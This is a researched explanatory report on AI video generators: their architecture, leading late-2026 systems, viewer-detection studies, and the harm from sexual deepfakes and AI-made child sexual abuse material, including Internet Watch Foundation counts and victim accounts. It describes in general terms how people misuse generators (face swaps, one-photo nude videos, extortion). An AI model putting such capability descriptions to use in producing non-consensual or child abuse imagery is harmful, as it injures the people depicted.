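# The dangers of realistic AI-generated video and the ethics of releasing video generators

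## What video generators can do and why their release is disputed

A video generator is an AI model that makes video, often with sound, from text, images or existing clips. In text-to-video, the user types a description and the model generates everything else. In image-to-video, the model continues from a picture the user provides. The first commercial systems open to the public appeared in 2023 and made short, silent clips. As of late 2026, the leading ones make up to 30 seconds of video with matching speech in a single pass, and users can extend the result to several minutes.

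The video generators that film studios and advertisers use can also make deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. The most serious cases are sexual deepfakes (sexual imagery of a real person, made with AI without that person's consent) and child sexual abuse material, a term that covers realistic AI-made imagery as well as photographs. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a generator, and in what form. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and outputs. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall it.

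### From noise to a clip

Developers train video generators on a large collection of videos with written captions, which teach the model which words go with which sights, sounds and movements. For its Omni Flash model, Google used captions at several levels of detail, filtered the videos for safety and quality, and removed near-duplicates, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026).

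Raw video is too bulky to work on directly, so a separate network, the encoder, compresses it first. In the research model presented in *JavisDiT++* (2026), which generates sound and video together, the encoder merges every four frames after the first into one and turns each 8-by-8 block of pixels into a single point that holds 16 numbers. Four frames of such a block contain 768 colour values, so this is about a 48-fold compression. The model then combines the points in 2-by-2 groups, and each group becomes a token, the unit that the main network processes. For sound, software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is from moment to moment, and a second encoder compresses that.

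The main network makes video by removing noise. It is a diffusion transformer that works on compressed video and learns by a method called flow matching, a design that *Ovi* (2025), a paper on another joint sound-and-video model, finds in most recent systems. During training, the developer blends a compressed video x with random noise n to get (1 − t)x + tn, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the caption and t, and predicts n − x, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a new video, the model starts with pure noise at t = 1 and steps back along the predicted direction until t = 0. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental impact of AI video, assumes 50 such steps per clip. A decoder then expands the result into ordinary frames.

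The user's text guides every step of generation. A common technique, classifier-free guidance, computes the model's prediction once with the text (v₁) and once without it (v₀), then exaggerates the difference by using v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀), with w above 1. An image can also guide the video, most simply when the system fixes it as the first frame and the model generates the rest. Similarly, reference clips can guide movement and recordings can guide voice.

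### Why length is hard

A transformer compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the clip's length. By the token formula that Coignion and colleagues use, a 15-second clip at 720p and 24 frames a second comes to about 328,000 tokens and a 30-second clip to about 652,000, so the longer clip needs roughly four times as many comparisons. *Vorch-Director* (2026) concludes that this design cannot generate minutes of video in a single pass. Developers instead generate a long video chunk by chunk, with each chunk conditioned on the ones before it.

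When a generator extends a video clip by clip, a face can slowly turn into a slightly different face, or the furniture can move. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) traces this problem to a mismatch between training and use. The model is trained to continue from clean frames, but in use it continues from its own output, which contains errors too small to see in one clip. These errors shift the starting point of the next clip, making its errors larger, which shifts the following clip's starting point even further.

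Researchers have made quick progress on keeping long videos consistent. *A²RD* (2026) tested several systems on five-minute videos and found that the older methods steadily lost consistency as the number of scenes grew. Settings were the hardest to keep consistent and objects the easiest. The paper's new method kept 96.7% consistency for characters, 91.8% for settings and 95.0% for objects, though a language model did the scoring, and a person who knows the face might be stricter. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) uses errors late in a video to correct how the model generates earlier chunks. It beat the methods it was compared with on average quality and consistency in both one-minute and four-minute videos.

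Commercial systems also now use more of the earlier footage when they extend a clip. Omni 1.1, the August 2026 version, draws on up to 10 seconds of it, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, while its predecessors used only the final second. If a character turned away two seconds before the join, the face did not appear in the footage the older models used. A cruder way to make a longer video is stitching, in which the user generates separate clips and cuts between them. Audiences are used to cuts, and a change of camera angle hides small differences between clips.

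### The leading systems in late 2026

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it can generate up to 30 seconds of video in a single pass, twice the previous limit, and several rounds of extension can lengthen a video to several minutes. One request can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material. Users can also edit the picture or sound at a chosen moment without redoing the whole clip.

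Its closest rival is Kling 4.0, which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou released on 15 October and which also generates 30 seconds of video in one pass. *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (杨, 2026) lists up to 15 pieces of reference material per request, up to ten key frames that fix what the picture shows at chosen points, and extension to two minutes. In side-by-side comparisons, it performed about as well as Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, with no clear lead, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio* (2026). At least three leading systems are therefore close in performance, which matters for any argument that one company could keep the capability out of circulation by withholding its own model.

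Google's model makes shorter clips and is cheap. On 5 November, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced 15-second clips and a 30% price cut. Google Cloud had listed the earlier price as $0.10 per second of video. The new price is about $0.07 per second at 720p. A full 15-second clip costs roughly $1.04, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a directory entry based on Google's price list. At 360p, the price is $0.023 per second, or about 35 cents for the same clip. Users can extend a clip in conversation by 3 to 10 seconds at a time, up to 30 seconds in total.

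Far longer videos come from services that build on other companies' models. One of these, Higgsfield, raised its limit in October from about one minute to more than ten, according to gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026). Before that, users had to stitch clips together by hand, which left visible inconsistencies. OpenAI, in its account of Higgsfield, describes earlier problems with characters drifting, products changing shape and long sequences breaking down. Higgsfield credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with keeping characters, lighting and scenes consistent in the longer videos. Nothing in late 2026 suggests, though, that a model can generate a ten-minute take in one pass.

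### How much video people generate

No company publishes an authoritative count of AI-generated videos, so Coignion and colleagues estimated the total for 2026 at between 6.2 and 9.5 billion. They measured only a small part of that directly. They crawled the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's generator, for 54 days before OpenAI closed the service in April, and recorded 3.3 million videos, a rate of 22 million a year. They also read the counter on the homepage of HeyGen, another video service, about every five minutes for 90 days, which gave a rate of 111 million a year. The two rates add up to a measured minimum of about 133 million videos a year.

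The rest comes from figures that six providers disclosed, which the researchers converted to yearly rates: about 360 million for Kling, 660 million for Google's Veo model in its Flow app, 430 million for MiniMax, 267 million for Vidu, 560 million for Higgsfield and 3.8 billion for xAI's Grok Imagine. Together with the floor, these total 6.2 billion. The upper end adds about 3.3 billion for sources the researchers could only guess at, including ByteDance, which discloses nothing, so they estimated its figure by comparison with its competitors.

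About 2% of the lower figure is based on measurement, and more than half is based on a single company's statement. xAI reported that Grok Imagine rendered 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, which the researchers divided by four because the service makes about four variations per request. Without that division, Grok Imagine alone would account for about 15 billion clips a year. The estimate probably also counts some clips twice, since Higgsfield resells other firms' models. But it leaves out Meta's and Midjourney's services, and several of the disclosures it uses date from 2025, so it may also undercount. The order of magnitude seems right, but the exact figure is unreliable.

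Most of the clips are short. In the Sora data, 76% lasted five seconds, and the average length across the estimate is about 6.5 seconds. The 2026 total is close to YouTube's yearly uploads in number of videos, but about 1% of them in seconds of footage.

### What each capability adds for a deceiver

A single release often combines realism, longer clips, sound, reference images and a low price. Each helps in a different way someone who wants to deceive or abuse others, and a developer can restrict some of them separately.

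A fake clip has to look real for anyone to believe it. ByteDance set out to remove the artificial look of AI video by improving skin, eyes, textures, lighting and colour, which are among the cues a careful viewer could once have used to spot a fake. A realistic clip of a flood or an explosion with a false caption can fake an event without showing any particular person's face.

A video's length probably matters less than headlines make it seem, since a fake explosion needs only a few seconds. A 30-second clip can show a scene develop, such as an argument that starts, escalates and ends in one unbroken take that resembles raw phone footage. Longer clips also give viewers more chances to notice mistakes, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind still listed complex motion and accurate on-screen text among Omni Flash's weaknesses.

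Adding speech to a generated video of a person can make them appear to say something they never said. Kling 4.0 matches lips to speech in several languages, and Kuaishou's feature list, reproduced in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026), includes American, British and Indian English accents as well as Cantonese and other regional speech. These features are as useful to impostors as to honest dubbing studios. Google's Omni Flash can change what a person says in existing footage, but Google DeepMind has restricted that ability while it works out how to offer it safely.

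A video generator that accepts reference photographs can depict private people, such as a classmate, a former partner or a bank's finance director, while one that works from text alone can depict only people it learned about in training, who are mostly famous. Omni 1.2 Flash also keeps a face steady when the camera angle changes, as AiSeek's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash extends video generation to 15 seconds* (2026) reports from Google's announcements. These abilities make likeness consent, which is a real person's permission for their face or voice to appear in generated video, a practical question. Google addresses it for personal avatars by making users record themselves reading out a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*.

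Lower prices matter much more for harassment and floods of junk, where each clip is worth almost nothing to its maker, than for a single large fraud, whose planner would pay a hundred times the current rate. At Google's 720p rate, a hundred 15-second clips cost about $104, and a person can make that many and keep only the most convincing. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, notes that free users can try the model's new features in Flow and Google Vids.

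Different abuses depend on different capabilities. A sexual deepfake needs a realistic image of a particular person but hardly any length or speech, while impersonation over a video call or in a voice message depends on the voice. Capping clips at ten seconds therefore does very little to prevent sexual deepfakes, whereas checking for consent when users upload photographs targets them directly.

### The dispute over release

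Video generators have substantial legitimate uses and are already used commercially. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the technical report on ByteDance's earlier model, names advertising, television effects, game animation and explainer videos, and promises lower production costs in all of them. ByteDance has an interest in making that claim, but buyers are acting as if it were true. Netflix reported in July 2026 that about 300 of its titles use generative AI in production, as Coignion and colleagues note. Teachers can make footage for a lesson without a film crew. Satirists benefit too, but their work is hard to reconcile with any rule requiring consent, because mocking a politician usually means depicting the politician without permission.

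People who favour release point to these gains and argue that similar tools are already available, so one more adds little harm. They add that a hosted service can refuse bad requests and put a watermark, a signal that marks the video as generated, into everything it makes. Opponents answer that filters sometimes fail, and that even a small failure rate across billions of videos leaves many victims. They also object that the user gets the benefit while the harm falls on others, such as a person shown in a sexual deepfake without their consent. Convincing fakes also let a person caught on real footage dismiss it as generated, an effect called the liar's dividend. Much of the dispute is about how much harm a release adds, which depends on the model. Withholding a hosted model prevents little if people already have an equally capable model with open weights on their own computers, but it prevents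 a good deal more if the new model is the first that can hold a stranger's face steady through 30 seconds of speech, at least until a competitor catches up.

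## Measuring whether viewers can tell generated video from real footage

A new video generator is more useful for deception if people often mistake its output for camera footage. A developer can measure this before release by showing people a mix of real and generated clips and asking which is which. Researchers have published several such tests since late 2025, and the results differ widely. Viewers recognised about 25% of the generated clips from one model and nearly 80% of those from another. The difference comes partly from the models and partly from how the researchers set up their tests.

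### Setting up a test

The real and generated clips should show the same kind of thing. If the real ones are shaky phone footage of floods and the generated ones are glossy shots of beaches, viewers can sort them by subject without looking for signs of AI. Researchers usually avoid this by making each fake from a real clip. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), the researchers gave the generator the first frame of a real video and a written description of the scene to produce a fake with the same setting and style. They cropped out visible watermarks and trimmed the clips to five seconds. Each viewer judged ten real and ten generated clips but never saw both versions of one scene, because they could then have compared the two.

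Viewers must also judge from the footage alone. Labels and watermarks obviously reveal the answer, but compression and length can too. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, built a test called RA-Bench from footage of wars, disasters and other crises. They re-encoded the real and generated clips in the same format so that compression would not separate them, but they controlled length less well. The real clips ran from 3 to 15 seconds, while the researchers aimed for 2 to 8 seconds in the generated ones, so a 12-second clip was almost certainly real. A reviewer who noticed this would seem better at recognising real footage than they are.

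Developers also run these tests. Runway, which makes the Gen-4.5 model, took the first frames of real videos of faces, people in motion, animals, nature and cities, and generated one continuation of each at default settings. It matched the real and generated clips in length and resolution and asked each participant for 20 judgements. Runway has an interest in the result, but other researchers could repeat the procedure to check it.

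### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Overall accuracy combines two errors, mistaking a generated clip for real and mistaking a real clip for generated, and the weight of each depends on how many clips of each kind are in the test. About 90% of the clips in RA-Bench's human test were generated. The reviewers got about 61% of their judgements right, but a person who always answered "generated" would have scored about 90%.

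Researchers can measure how well viewers tell generated video from real footage by comparing two rates. The hit rate, h, is the share of generated clips that viewers call generated, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of real clips that they call generated. Suspicious viewers have higher rates of both than trusting viewers, so neither rate is very informative alone. The difference, h − f, is more informative because it is zero for anyone who cannot tell the clips apart, however suspicious they are.

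Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) explain in *DF26* that if a generated clip carries no visible trace of generation, viewers will still call it fake about as often as they call real clips fake. Viewers in their test called real clips fake 24% of the time, so a hit rate of 24% on generated clips would mean that the generator had fooled them completely. The same reasoning undercuts one of the paper's headline claims, that its average hit rate of 52.6% is near chance. The viewers did badly, but they were not guessing, because they called fake clips fake more than twice as often as real ones.

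Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a viewer's ability from their leaning:

d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The value d′ measures a viewer's ability to tell generated video from real footage, and is zero for someone who cannot. The value c is positive when a viewer leans towards answering "real" and negative when they lean towards "AI".

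A developer that reports only the share of people who pass a threshold can make a modest ability to spot generated video look like no ability. Runway's method singles out participants who got at least 15 of their 20 answers right. Someone who guesses reaches 15 only about 2% of the time, so the threshold excludes most lucky guessers. But a viewer who is right five times out of eight, which is clearly better than guessing, reaches it only about 18% of the time.

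### What viewers got right and wrong

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people the same 36 silent clips, each 8 to 12 seconds long. Half were real. Designers made the other 18, six by each of three methods: text-to-video with Google's Veo 3, image-to-video with Lightricks' LTX Video, and outpainting, which extends real footage beyond the edges of its frame, with Alibaba's Wan VACE. Viewers answered correctly 60% of the time overall. They recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted ones and 43% of the text-to-video ones, and they got 64% of the real clips right. They therefore mistook 36% of the real clips for generated ones, only seven points below the rate at which they identified the Veo 3 clips as generated. The two rates would be equal if viewers could not tell Veo 3 clips from real footage at all.

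Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues leaned slightly towards answering "real", although the paper concludes that they have a general bias towards assuming that a video is AI-made. They answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and, averaged over the three methods, for 57% of the generated ones. Half the clips were generated, so about 46% of all answers were "AI", and the formula above gives a c of roughly 0.09. The paper's claim does hold for real footage of nature, which viewers identified correctly only 48% of the time.

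The 79% for image-to-video is also hard to interpret because each method used a different model. Image-to-video may be easier to spot, or LTX Video may just have been less convincing than Veo 3. Shykula and colleagues made a better comparison by running three open-weight models in both modes. Starting from a real image made the fakes harder to spot for two of the models. Viewers caught 25% rather than 45% of the clips from LTX 2.3, and 34% rather than 52% from Wan 2.2. For HunyuanVideo 1.5, the two modes were about equal. The lower detection rates are what one would expect, because a real first frame gives the model a real face, room and light to copy. They are also the more worrying result, because a person who wants to depict someone in particular will usually start from a photograph.

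The clips showed one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 muted five-second clips per session, and the researchers estimate that about 118 people took part. The same people also judged clips from two older collections of deepfakes. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in those collections, compared with 52.6% of the new ones, and did about equally well on the real clips from all three sources. That points to better generators, since more gullible viewers would have missed the older fakes just as often.

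Some models fooled viewers far more often than average. Viewers caught 25.2% of LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips, about the same as the 24% of real clips they would wrongly label as generated. The 25.2% figure is based on only 107 answers and could easily be off by eight points, but it is still a remarkable result for a model that anyone can download. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, which had the highest rating of the seven models in the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's ranking of text-to-video quality. The lowest-rated of the seven, HunyuanVideo 1.5, fooled people much more often than Grok Imagine did. A developer therefore can't use a quality leaderboard in place of a test with viewers.

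RA-Bench is the largest of these tests by number of judgements. Liang and colleagues started with 1,830 real clips in ten categories of socially sensitive events. They gave the first frame and a written description of each clip to nine generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. Twenty students with the same training labelled the clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated", with three students judging each clip. They made 53,550 judgements in total, nearly 2,700 per person.

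The students correctly identified 60.3% of the generated clips, called 33.9% of them real, and were uncertain about the rest. They also called 22.8% of the real clips generated. The share of generated clips they identified averaged 68.6% for the four generators with open weights and 52.9% for the five commercial ones. It was lower for Kling, at 45.1%, and for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, at 40.7%. The students called 51.9% of Seedance's clips real. Seedance's content filter had blocked about a sixth of the requests, so its results cover only the scenes that the filter allowed.

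One student caught 18.8% of the fakes and another caught 87.5%, and the share of real clips they identified correctly ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%. With only twenty students, the average rates could have been quite different if the researchers had recruited other people. The ranking of the generators is more reliable, because all twenty students did worse on the commercial models than on the open ones, and leaving out any one student did not change the order.

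The best evidence on the general public comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of 973 adults recruited in quotas that roughly matched the US population. Each person judged nine real and nine generated clips of everyday scenes such as cooking or wildlife, without sound, and no one saw both the real and the generated clip on the same topic. The generated clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People were right 62.5% of the time and showed no significant bias toward answering "real" or "generated" (the average response bias, c, was 0.02).

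| Test | Viewers | Generated clips called generated (h) | Real clips called generated (f) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 36% | 21 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 61.5% | 36.5% | 25 |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60.3% | 22.8% | 37.5 |

Liang and colleagues' gap isn't strictly comparable with the others, because their students could answer "uncertain". Differences in clip length may also make it look better than it is.

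### What a viewer's verdict is worth

A person who sees a suspicious clip wants to know how likely it is to be fake, and a hit rate doesn't give that. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of all videos in a given place that are in fact generated. If a share b of the clips is generated, then the chance that a clip is generated, given that a viewer calls it generated, is

bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

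Suppose one clip in ten is generated and viewers perform as they did on RA-Bench. Out of 1,000 clips, they would correctly identify 60 of the 100 generated ones and mistake 205 of the 900 real ones (22.8%) for generated. They would be right about only 60 of the 265 clips they call generated, or 23%. If all the generated clips came from Seedance 2.0, that share would drop to about 17%.

How often a verdict of "generated" is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of clips that are generated. In RA-Bench, nine clips in ten were generated, and the verdict was right 96% of the time. If one clip in a hundred were generated, it would be right less than 3% of the time. The verdict is more likely to be right than wrong only when generated clips make up more than about 27% of what a viewer sees. At a base rate of one in ten, a verdict of "real" lowers the chance that a clip is generated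 from 10% to about 5%. The reliability of automatic detectors depends on the base rate in the same way.

This calculation assumes that h and f stay the same wherever people watch, and they probably don't. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, an experiment with 100 people, one group first watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The first group reported more doubt about the authenticity of these later videos and less confidence in their own judgement. If exposure to AI video raises the false-alarm rate, an accusation is even less reliable than the 23% suggests, and people who want to dismiss inconvenient real footage will find it easier to convince others.

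### Confidence, sharing and belief

Whether a fake spreads depends on what people do after judging it. For each clip, Xue and colleagues asked participants how certain they were of their answer and how likely they would be to share the clip with family or friends. They measured overconfidence as stated certainty minus actual success rate. On average, participants were 64% certain and 62.5% accurate, but the least and most accurate participants misjudged how well they would do. Before the test, the least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

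Overall, more overconfident viewers were more willing to share clips, with each standard deviation of overconfidence associated with an increase of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, where the average answer was only 2.4. Overconfidence was associated with more willingness to share clips that viewers believed were human-made, but less willingness to share those they believed were AI-generated. This is worrying because people are most willing to share the fakes that fool them completely.

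There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. It is a correlation, and the same people gave both ratings within seconds of each other. Being wrong more often also raises the excessive-certainty score, even when a person's stated certainty stays the same, so the measure can't fully separate overconfidence from difficulty judging the clips. The test also asked people to judge where a clip came from just before asking about sharing, which social feeds don't do.

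Whether viewers believe a video is a separate question from whether they can tell it was generated. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) measured belief directly in three online experiments, each with between 333 and 365 participants in the final analysis. People watched either an original or an altered recording of a lesson about viruses and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was. In the first two experiments, the altered version had a semi-transparent copy of the picture drifting over the original, which made the lesson less credible. The third used a deepfake of the presenter's face, a synthetic version of the narration, or both. The flaws the AI left also lowered credibility, though people learned about as much as from the original.

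This suggests that visible flaws give viewers some protection even when they are watching to learn something. But the fakes date from 2023, and the researchers made them with a model that animated a face in a square of 256 by 256 pixels, which they then pasted into the recording. Generators in 2026 leave far fewer flaws, so if the flaws were what made people doubt the lesson, much of the protection has probably gone. How much is unknown, because nobody has repeated the experiments with current models.

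### Where the tests fall short

Studies differ in whether researchers select the clips by hand. Sarfraz and colleagues had their designers make several candidates for each clip and kept the best. Xue and colleagues screened theirs for realism. Runway used the model's first output, which is a fair measure of what an ordinary user gets. A hoaxer will throw away the failures, though, which can make a large difference. In RA-Bench, all three assigned students called 1,080 of the 16,038 generated clips real, and two further reviewers both agreed about 633 of those. That is 4% of all the generated clips, but 10% of the ones from Seedance 2.0 (159 of 1,522). Someone who made ten clips with Seedance could therefore expect about one to fool all five viewers. Some clips will have passed by luck or because their reviewers were trusting, but a hoaxer can benefit from luck too.

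All four tests in the table played the clips without sound, although the leading models now generate matching speech. Leaving out sound could bias the results either way, because a voice out of sync with the lips can expose a fake, while a natural one may stop people from looking closely. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 people tried to tell generated clips from real ones while the researchers varied how well the sound and picture matched. Accuracy was highest when people had visual cues, so most of the evidence may well be in the picture. But participants chose between two clips, knowing one was fake, which is easier than judging a single clip in a feed.

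Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, and Sarfraz and colleagues told theirs to pay attention to motion, edges and inconsistent rendering. People scrolling through their phones rarely look that closely, so hit rates in daily life are probably lower than in these tests. False-alarm rates are probably lower too, since a warning makes people suspicious of real footage. It is unclear how the two changes would combine to alter the 23%. The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty. Students made up two of the four panels, and Xue and colleagues found that older adults did worse without being correspondingly less confident.

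These tests also predate Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0, which can generate 30-second takes. Shykula and colleagues made their commercial clips in March 2026, and the strongest generators in RA-Bench included Seedance 2.0. The generated clips lasted five seconds in Shykula and colleagues' test, at most about eight in RA-Bench, and at most twelve in Sarfraz and colleagues' test.

The extra mistakes in a longer clip help only viewers who are still looking for them, and some evidence suggests that people decide early. In Shykula and colleagues' test, people could replay each five-second clip up to ten times, but they typically took 6.5 seconds to give a correct answer and 8.7 seconds to give a wrong one. This means many of them decided after a single viewing. It is unknown whether they would do the same with a 30-second clip.

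Few researchers have directly tested how a video's length affects viewers' ability to tell whether it is real. *Towards Understanding Perceptual Differences between Genuine and Face-Swapped Videos* (2021) compared recognition at different lengths, but it used face swaps, which leave the rest of the footage real. A more recent study by Davodi, Barrington, Farid and Cooper, in the CVPR Workshops' *Authenticity & Provenance in the age of Generative AI* (2026), examines viewing duration. Xue and colleagues cite it as evidence that people's ability to spot generated video varies with length. Neither study settles how well viewers can detect half a minute of continuous, generated speech. A developer preparing to release a model that can produce such clips could test this fairly cheaply by cutting the same matched scenes to 5, 15 and 30 seconds, keeping the sound, and showing each viewer only one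 version of each scene.

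## Estimating the harm from sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

A sexual deepfake harms the person it shows even if everyone who watches it knows it is fake, so tests of whether viewers can spot fakes cannot put an upper limit on this harm. A girl whose classmates used an AI app to make nude images of her when she was 14 felt "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photo would have caused. An "AI-generated" label would tell her classmates that the images are fake, but they would still have seen them.

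Her account appears in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). The foundation is a British charity that searches the internet for child sexual abuse material, takes reports of it from the public and works to get it removed. Its counts are among the most detailed available, but they have to be read carefully.

### From still images to video

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) first found child sexual abuse videos made with generative AI in early 2024. In the earliest ones, someone had put a known child victim's face onto an adult in existing pornography, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The first fully generated video came soon afterwards and looked like a choppy series of stills. By the end of 2025, analysts were finding videos with several characters, changes of location and generated voices, including children's, according to the IWF's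 *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

A face swap is limited to what an existing recording shows, but a model that generates the whole scene is not. Analysts now see material that depicts survivors of past abuse in scenes that never happened, often worse than those in the original recordings.

Making a video also takes much less effort than it used to. Some websites need only one picture of a child, and apps that began by removing clothing from still pictures can now also produce sexual videos. In at least two cases, young people in the UK reported clips of themselves that seemed to have been made from an ordinary, fully clothed selfie.

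AI-made videos also tend to show more severe abuse. UK law sorts this material into three categories, of which Category A, the most severe, includes rape and sexual torture. In 2025, 65% of the AI-made videos that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed were in Category A, compared with 43% of its other criminal videos. According to the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-made stills were also more often in Category A than other stills (23% against 15%), but they were more often in the least severe category too (64% against 50%). The foundation concludes that offenders use AI to make more extreme material than they could otherwise obtain. That is plausible, especially for video, but the percentages cover only what analysts found, and the forums where people share AI-made material may differ from the places where analysts find the rest.

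### Who is targeted and what victims report

Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made stills for which the foundation recorded the child's sex in 2025, and in 98% of those from the first half of 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Children aged 7 to 10 were the largest age group in 2025, at 44%. These are shares of images and may not match the shares of children, because some people generate many images of the same child.

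Some victims are survivors of earlier abuse, and offenders train models on recordings of it. One survivor, whom the foundation calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Other victims are child actors or young athletes, whose pictures are easy to find. Many are classmates of the person who makes the images. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, groups on the messaging app Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Safeguards designed only to stop adult sex offenders would therefore miss many of the people who make or share these images.

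Boys are rare in the AI-made images, but teenage boys are particular targets of sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. Extortionists no longer need a real picture because they can make a fake one. The foundation has heard from girls who were terrified that their parents or friends would see the fakes.

Survivors whose abuse was filmed describe further harm from altered images. A woman whom *The Guardian* calls Megan, abused more than a decade earlier, feared that such images could make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse. Deepfakes also affect children who have never appeared in one. The Children's Commissioner for England found that some girls post less online to protect themselves, and compared this to avoiding walking home alone at night.

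The figures on lasting effects come from a related group, survivors of filmed abuse. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of these survivors said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey is good evidence about survivors like Megan, whose images offenders now rework, but it predates today's generators and can't show how common such fear is among teenagers whose classmates have made a fake of them.

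Wholly generated child abuse material has victims whenever the model has learned from recordings of real children, although some people argue that it has none and might even divert people from images of real abuse. Convincing fakes also take up investigators' time, because police may search for a child who does not exist while a real child still needs help. This part of the harm does depend on realism.

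The Internet Watch Foundation says there is no evidence that AI material reduces offending. It cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. The respondents were dark web users of such material describing their own behaviour, and the survey came before photorealistic AI video, so it can't show how often AI material leads to contact abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) gives a more recent figure from the UK helpline Stop It Now. Of the callers who had viewed AI-made images, 91% had also viewed images of real children. This is evidence against the idea that AI images are a harmless substitute, though people who call a helpline may not be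 typical.

### What the hotline counted

In January 2026, the foundation reported finding 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its later report gives 3,443. Videos and still images together totaled 8,029 in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Euronews, *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds*, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
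|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | — |
| AI-made still images | about 6,990 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | — |
| Helpline reports in which a child suspected a fake | — | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports with imagery that met the legal threshold | — | 221 | 268 |

The 2024 figure for stills comes from subtracting the other numbers from the foundation's two-year total of 15,036. The figures it released in October 2026 cover only still images, so they do not show whether the rise in videos has continued.

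The size of the increase in 2025 depends on what is counted. The number of videos rose about 265-fold, partly because it started so low. Reports containing AI material rose 154%. The total number of items rose only 14% because the number of stills fell by about a third. Analysts suspect that some people switched from making pictures to making videos, but the foundation does not record this.

The number of stills then rose sharply. The 6,310 found in six months of 2026 is about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, but 2025 was a low year. Compared with 2024, the rate has risen by about 80%. The foundation gives two totals for 2025 (4,512 and 4,586 stills), but which one is used makes little difference to the comparison.

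AI-made material was still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2025, making up 5.4% of 63,682 criminal videos and 1% of 449,298 images. The average report with AI material contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large finds can move the yearly total. The foundation also cautions that the number of videos depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

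Better generators can lower the count. According to *Harm without limits*, analysts record an item as AI-made only when the source or the file's metadata indicates it. Euronews also lists visible mistakes and the victim's word as grounds. The foundation says its experts can sometimes recognise a generated image only because they know the child and know the scene never happened. A convincing fake of an unknown child may therefore be recorded as a real photograph. If analysts recognised nearly all the generated videos in one year and half of them in the next, the true number could double while the count barely changed. The count also misses material on private devices or in encrypted chats.

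### What children report

Report Remove, a confidential service that the Internet Watch Foundation runs with the counselling service Childline, lets people under 18 in the UK report sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. The foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. In 268 of the 420, analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material.

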